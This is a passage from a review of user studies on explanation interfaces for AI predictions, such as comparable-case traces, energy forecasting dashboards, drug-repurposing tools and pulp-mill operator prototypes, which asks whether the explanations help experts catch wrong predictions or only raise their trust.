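Leaving the columns closed can still be sensible, because the folded table already shows the adjustments and the AI's errors. It becomes overreliance if he stops reading the adjustments too, and the sessions don't show whether he did. But he stopped opening the columns because earlier cases had gone well, which is worrying. A careful user would open them when an adjustment looked odd or the errors were large. The click records from the large experiment could show whether people opened the columns less as the session went on, and whether an odd adjustment made them open the columns again.

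### The energy pilot

None of the published student comments is about a building. Zhang and colleagues then left energy use out of the large experiment because pilot participants "struggled to form a good mental model of the domain". They don't report how many people were in the pilot or exactly what went wrong.

A mental model here means a rough idea of what is normal and of how each attribute affects consumption. Without one, nobody can judge the direction or size of an adjustment. For example, the first comparable in the published energy table is an educational building of 18,500 square feet that used 2 kWh in an hour. A building engineer might object that this is very little for a building of that size, even at midnight, since one electric kettle running for an hour uses about as much. The recorded value or its unit may be wrong, but the table gives the AI's error on this building as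 0%, so nothing on the screen suggests a problem.

Members of the public would probably struggle even more with drug sensitivity, because few of them have ever seen an IC50 or know what value would be normal for a given drug.

Recruiting biologists would solve only part of the problem. A cancer biologist may well have expectations about which tumours depend on the proteins that uprosertib blocks, but none about whether a different growth medium should raise the IC50 by 2.5 µM. Researchers could test this with little effort by showing several biologists the steps with the amounts hidden and asking whether each change should raise or lower the IC50. If the biologists disagree about a step, it is of little use to them for checking the prediction.

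### What property professionals wanted

Zhang and colleagues interviewed five property professionals with three to seven years of valuation experience. The interviews show what people with a good mental model look for. The professionals compared seven displays: no explanation, linear adjustments, the full trace, and four traces that each ignored one of the program's goals for readability. They commented on how clear and useful the displays were, but did not have to estimate a price or find an error.

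The valuers wanted one change per step. One said this matched the real workflow, although another would accept several changes to the same attribute if they showed a curved effect more accurately. The valuers didn't expect prices to move in only one direction, because real adjustments go both up and down. The program's penalty for reversals in value is therefore of little use to them.

Large adjustments made participants suspicious. One valuer took them as a sign that "the comparables are not similar enough". This conflicts with the program's bias toward even steps, which can lead it to divide one large change into several small ones. A student also questioned a linear adjustment of 1,500 square feet for a house of only 3,000, and said that such extreme adjustments didn't appear with the trace. The difference in size between two houses doesn't depend on the method, so either the student had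 closer comparables in the trace version, or the program had spread the difference over several steps, which hid the warning sign but left the comparables just as dissimilar. The folded table gives the total for each attribute, and a valuer should judge that total.

The professionals disagreed about the hypothetical houses. One distrusted them because they have no market price. Another, who often struggled to find enough comparables, thought they could serve as additional references. That would be circular, because their values come from the AI whose prediction the valuer is supposed to check, so they add no market evidence.

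The valuers' own adjustments are also an imperfect standard. One valuer said that companies use different calculation methods, and another said of the rules, "we only use them, not derive them". An AI adjustment that seems odd to such a valuer may conflict with the market or only with her employer's rule.

### Energy specialists

No published study appears to have tested a step-by-step comparison table with people who work in energy or drug research, though a few studies have tested other explanations with them.

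*Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study on energy. Three specialists with 10 to 20 years of experience answered questions about a model that forecasts an office building's hourly electricity use from the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and earlier consumption. They answered five questions with a dashboard and then five similar ones with a chat assistant. One question was how a prediction would change if the indoor temperature changed to 20 degrees, which is much like a single step of a trace. Another was how large the error in a prediction was.

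The AI's errors were therefore visible, but the specialists only had to look them up. They never had to decide whether to accept a prediction, so the study can't measure appropriate reliance, although the paper says its design emphasised this. The paper also mentions a task of identifying a case where the model makes an error, which would have come closer to measuring reliance, but the printed questionnaire doesn't include it.

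The three specialists answered five questions with each interface and got 93% right with the dashboard and 100% with the chat, a difference of one answer. All three used the chat second, so practice could explain the difference. The study does show that experienced energy staff can get a what-if result and an error figure from either interface. All three specialists would gladly use the chat again.

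Other energy research examines what specialists prefer. In *Exploring Commonalities in Explanation Frameworks*, Barbu, Domnich and colleagues (2024) interviewed energy experts and gave them and five others a questionnaire. The operational managers they had in mind were willing to give up some accuracy for a model that was easier to explain. One stated aim was to increase decision-makers' trust in the predictions of a sufficiently accurate model so that they would adopt it. *Facilitating AI and System Operator Synergy* (2024), on forecasting next-day power grid demand, also credits explainability with building trust and beginning to overcome operators' reluctance to use AI.

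A tool for checking predictions needs an objective other than raising trust. A designer who wants to raise trust has an obvious reason to remove the row showing the AI's errors on similar buildings, even though that row may be the most useful one for someone who has to catch a bad forecast.

In a larger study, *Explainable AI for tailored electricity consumption feedback* (Wastensteiner, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) tested five charts with 152 participants. The charts explained patterns in individual customers' electricity use to encourage them to save electricity. Participants could understand the patterns, but the researchers concluded that such charts should follow familiar forms if people are to understand them well. Property appraisers are familiar with the comparison grid, but energy staff may be more used to curves of consumption over time, so they could struggle with the grid before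 they reach the first adjustment.

### Specialists in drugs and treatment

Drug specialists have tested explanations mainly for drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* describes TxGNN, a model that predicts which drugs could treat which diseases. TxGNN explains a prediction with a chain of recorded links, for example from a drug to a protein and from that protein to a disease. DrugExplorer, an earlier tool that Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) describe in *molIEreVIS*, displays the same kind of chain.

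Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists each judged 16 of TxGNN's predictions, of which 12 were right and four were wrong. Their accuracy was 46% higher with explanations than without (p = .044), and their confidence was 49% higher.

The 46% rise in accuracy could have come from the specialists accepting more predictions, right or wrong, when they saw explanations. A rise that large is possible only if their accuracy without explanations was 68% or lower, and accepting all 16 predictions would have scored 75%. Separate results for the wrong predictions would show whether this happened, but the 12 participants made only 48 judgements about wrong predictions in total. The paper reports that explanations made people more confident about correct predictions, but a company would also want to know whether they became more confident about wrong ones.

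Alnouri and colleagues watched three experts at the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, each with two to four years of experience in the field, use a tool the team had built. The tool ranks diseases that a drug might treat, based on how the drug acts on the body. A diagram shows the evidence passing through eight layers, from the drug's molecular targets to the final score. This is the closest thing in drug research to a trace, because a user can see how the score is produced in stages.

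In one of the researchers' examples, a small amount of opposing evidence about gene activity almost cancels a much larger amount of supporting evidence, because an intermediate step puts different kinds of evidence on a common scale. A reader who saw only the final score would miss this. The example is good evidence that intermediate steps can expose a questionable calculation, but the researchers pointed out the problem themselves and don't report that any of the three experts noticed it.

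The experts explored the tool freely, with no planted errors or predefined right answers. One checked the ranking against a case she knew. She found the drug mechanism's original use near the top and said, "That's a good sign!" This test was probably too easy, because the tool draws partly on scientific articles, which are likely to discuss the original use at length. Another expert looked up a disease they had in mind, found a low rank and little evidence, and was not surprised. Both results matched what the experts expected, so these checks don't show how they would respond to a result that contradicted their expectations.

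The three experts also ran into problems during the sessions. All of them overlooked that some diseases shared the same rank. Two found the part of the tool that displays chains of recorded links overloaded. One switched back and forth between the diagrams for two diseases because the tool could not show them side by side, as a comparison table does.

*Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports a smaller study that measured only satisfaction. Two life-science graduates rated pairs of explanations for ten suggested drug uses. Their ratings favoured the new method in all ten pairs, but they provide little evidence about whether the explanations help people check predictions.

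In *Why?* (2021), three researchers who study HIV and vaccines spent several weeks assessing PolicyExplainer, a tool that answers questions about an AI's treatment decisions. All three found it easy to use and understand, and two said that the questions and answers helped them think through conflicting views. But in some sessions a visualisation expert operated the software for them, so their comments are weak evidence of how well they could use it alone.

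*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) concerns clinicians who used an AI's treatment recommendations for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI sorts each patient into one of 750 states and recommends one of 25 treatments for that state. For a similar past patient, the hospital knows only the outcome of the treatment that the patient received. A comparison table would therefore have no residual for past patients whose clinician chose a different treatment from the one the AI would have recommended.

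### Operators at a pulp mill

Industrial operators may be better placed because they have long records of what happened. Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the Comparables study, observed and interviewed ten control-room operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants for *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*. The operators try to keep the kappa value, which indicates how much lignin remains in the pulp, near a target of about 30.

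When a value drifted, they first looked at related readings from up to eight hours earlier. If the cause was still unclear, they looked back weeks, months or a year for a similar situation and what had worked then. They were already reasoning from similar past cases before they had an explanation tool.

The prototype built on this habit. Beside a forecast of the kappa value, it showed five similar past situations in which the value had stayed between 27 and 32, and a chart of how much each sensor influenced the model. The researchers call these past situations counterfactuals, although they are real, unaltered cases.

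Choosing past cases by their outcome helps an operator bring the process back to its target, but it doesn't help anyone check the forecast. If the model forecasts a kappa value of 38 and the five past situations all ended near 30, that isn't evidence against the forecast, because the software had excluded every situation that ended at 38. To help someone check the forecast, the software would have to pick the most similar situations regardless of their outcome and show what the model had predicted for each.

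Five operators from one plant tried the prototype in February 2024. They answered questions about the charts with a facilitator's help, investigated a sample forecast and filled in a survey. Four of the five said the past cases and the sensor chart together best helped them understand the predictions. Three chose the past cases alone as the best help for deciding what to adjust.

Nearly all the operators made heavy use of the panel that compares past and present readings. Some were dissatisfied when the past readings didn't match the present ones exactly. Adjustments could help, but only for differences that the sensors record. The operators also wanted to know when a past situation had occurred, where the readings came from and what else was going on at the time, because outside events often affect the process. An energy table lacks this context too, so a user can't tell whether a school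 with the same size, temperature and hour was closed for the holidays.

The prototype also contained unintended errors. Some sensors had the wrong names and descriptions, both in the model and on the screen. The researchers discovered this too late to fix it, so they told the operators and asked them to treat the prototype as a mock-up. The operators therefore didn't have to detect the errors themselves, and any who failed to explain the sample forecast may have been misled by a wrong label.
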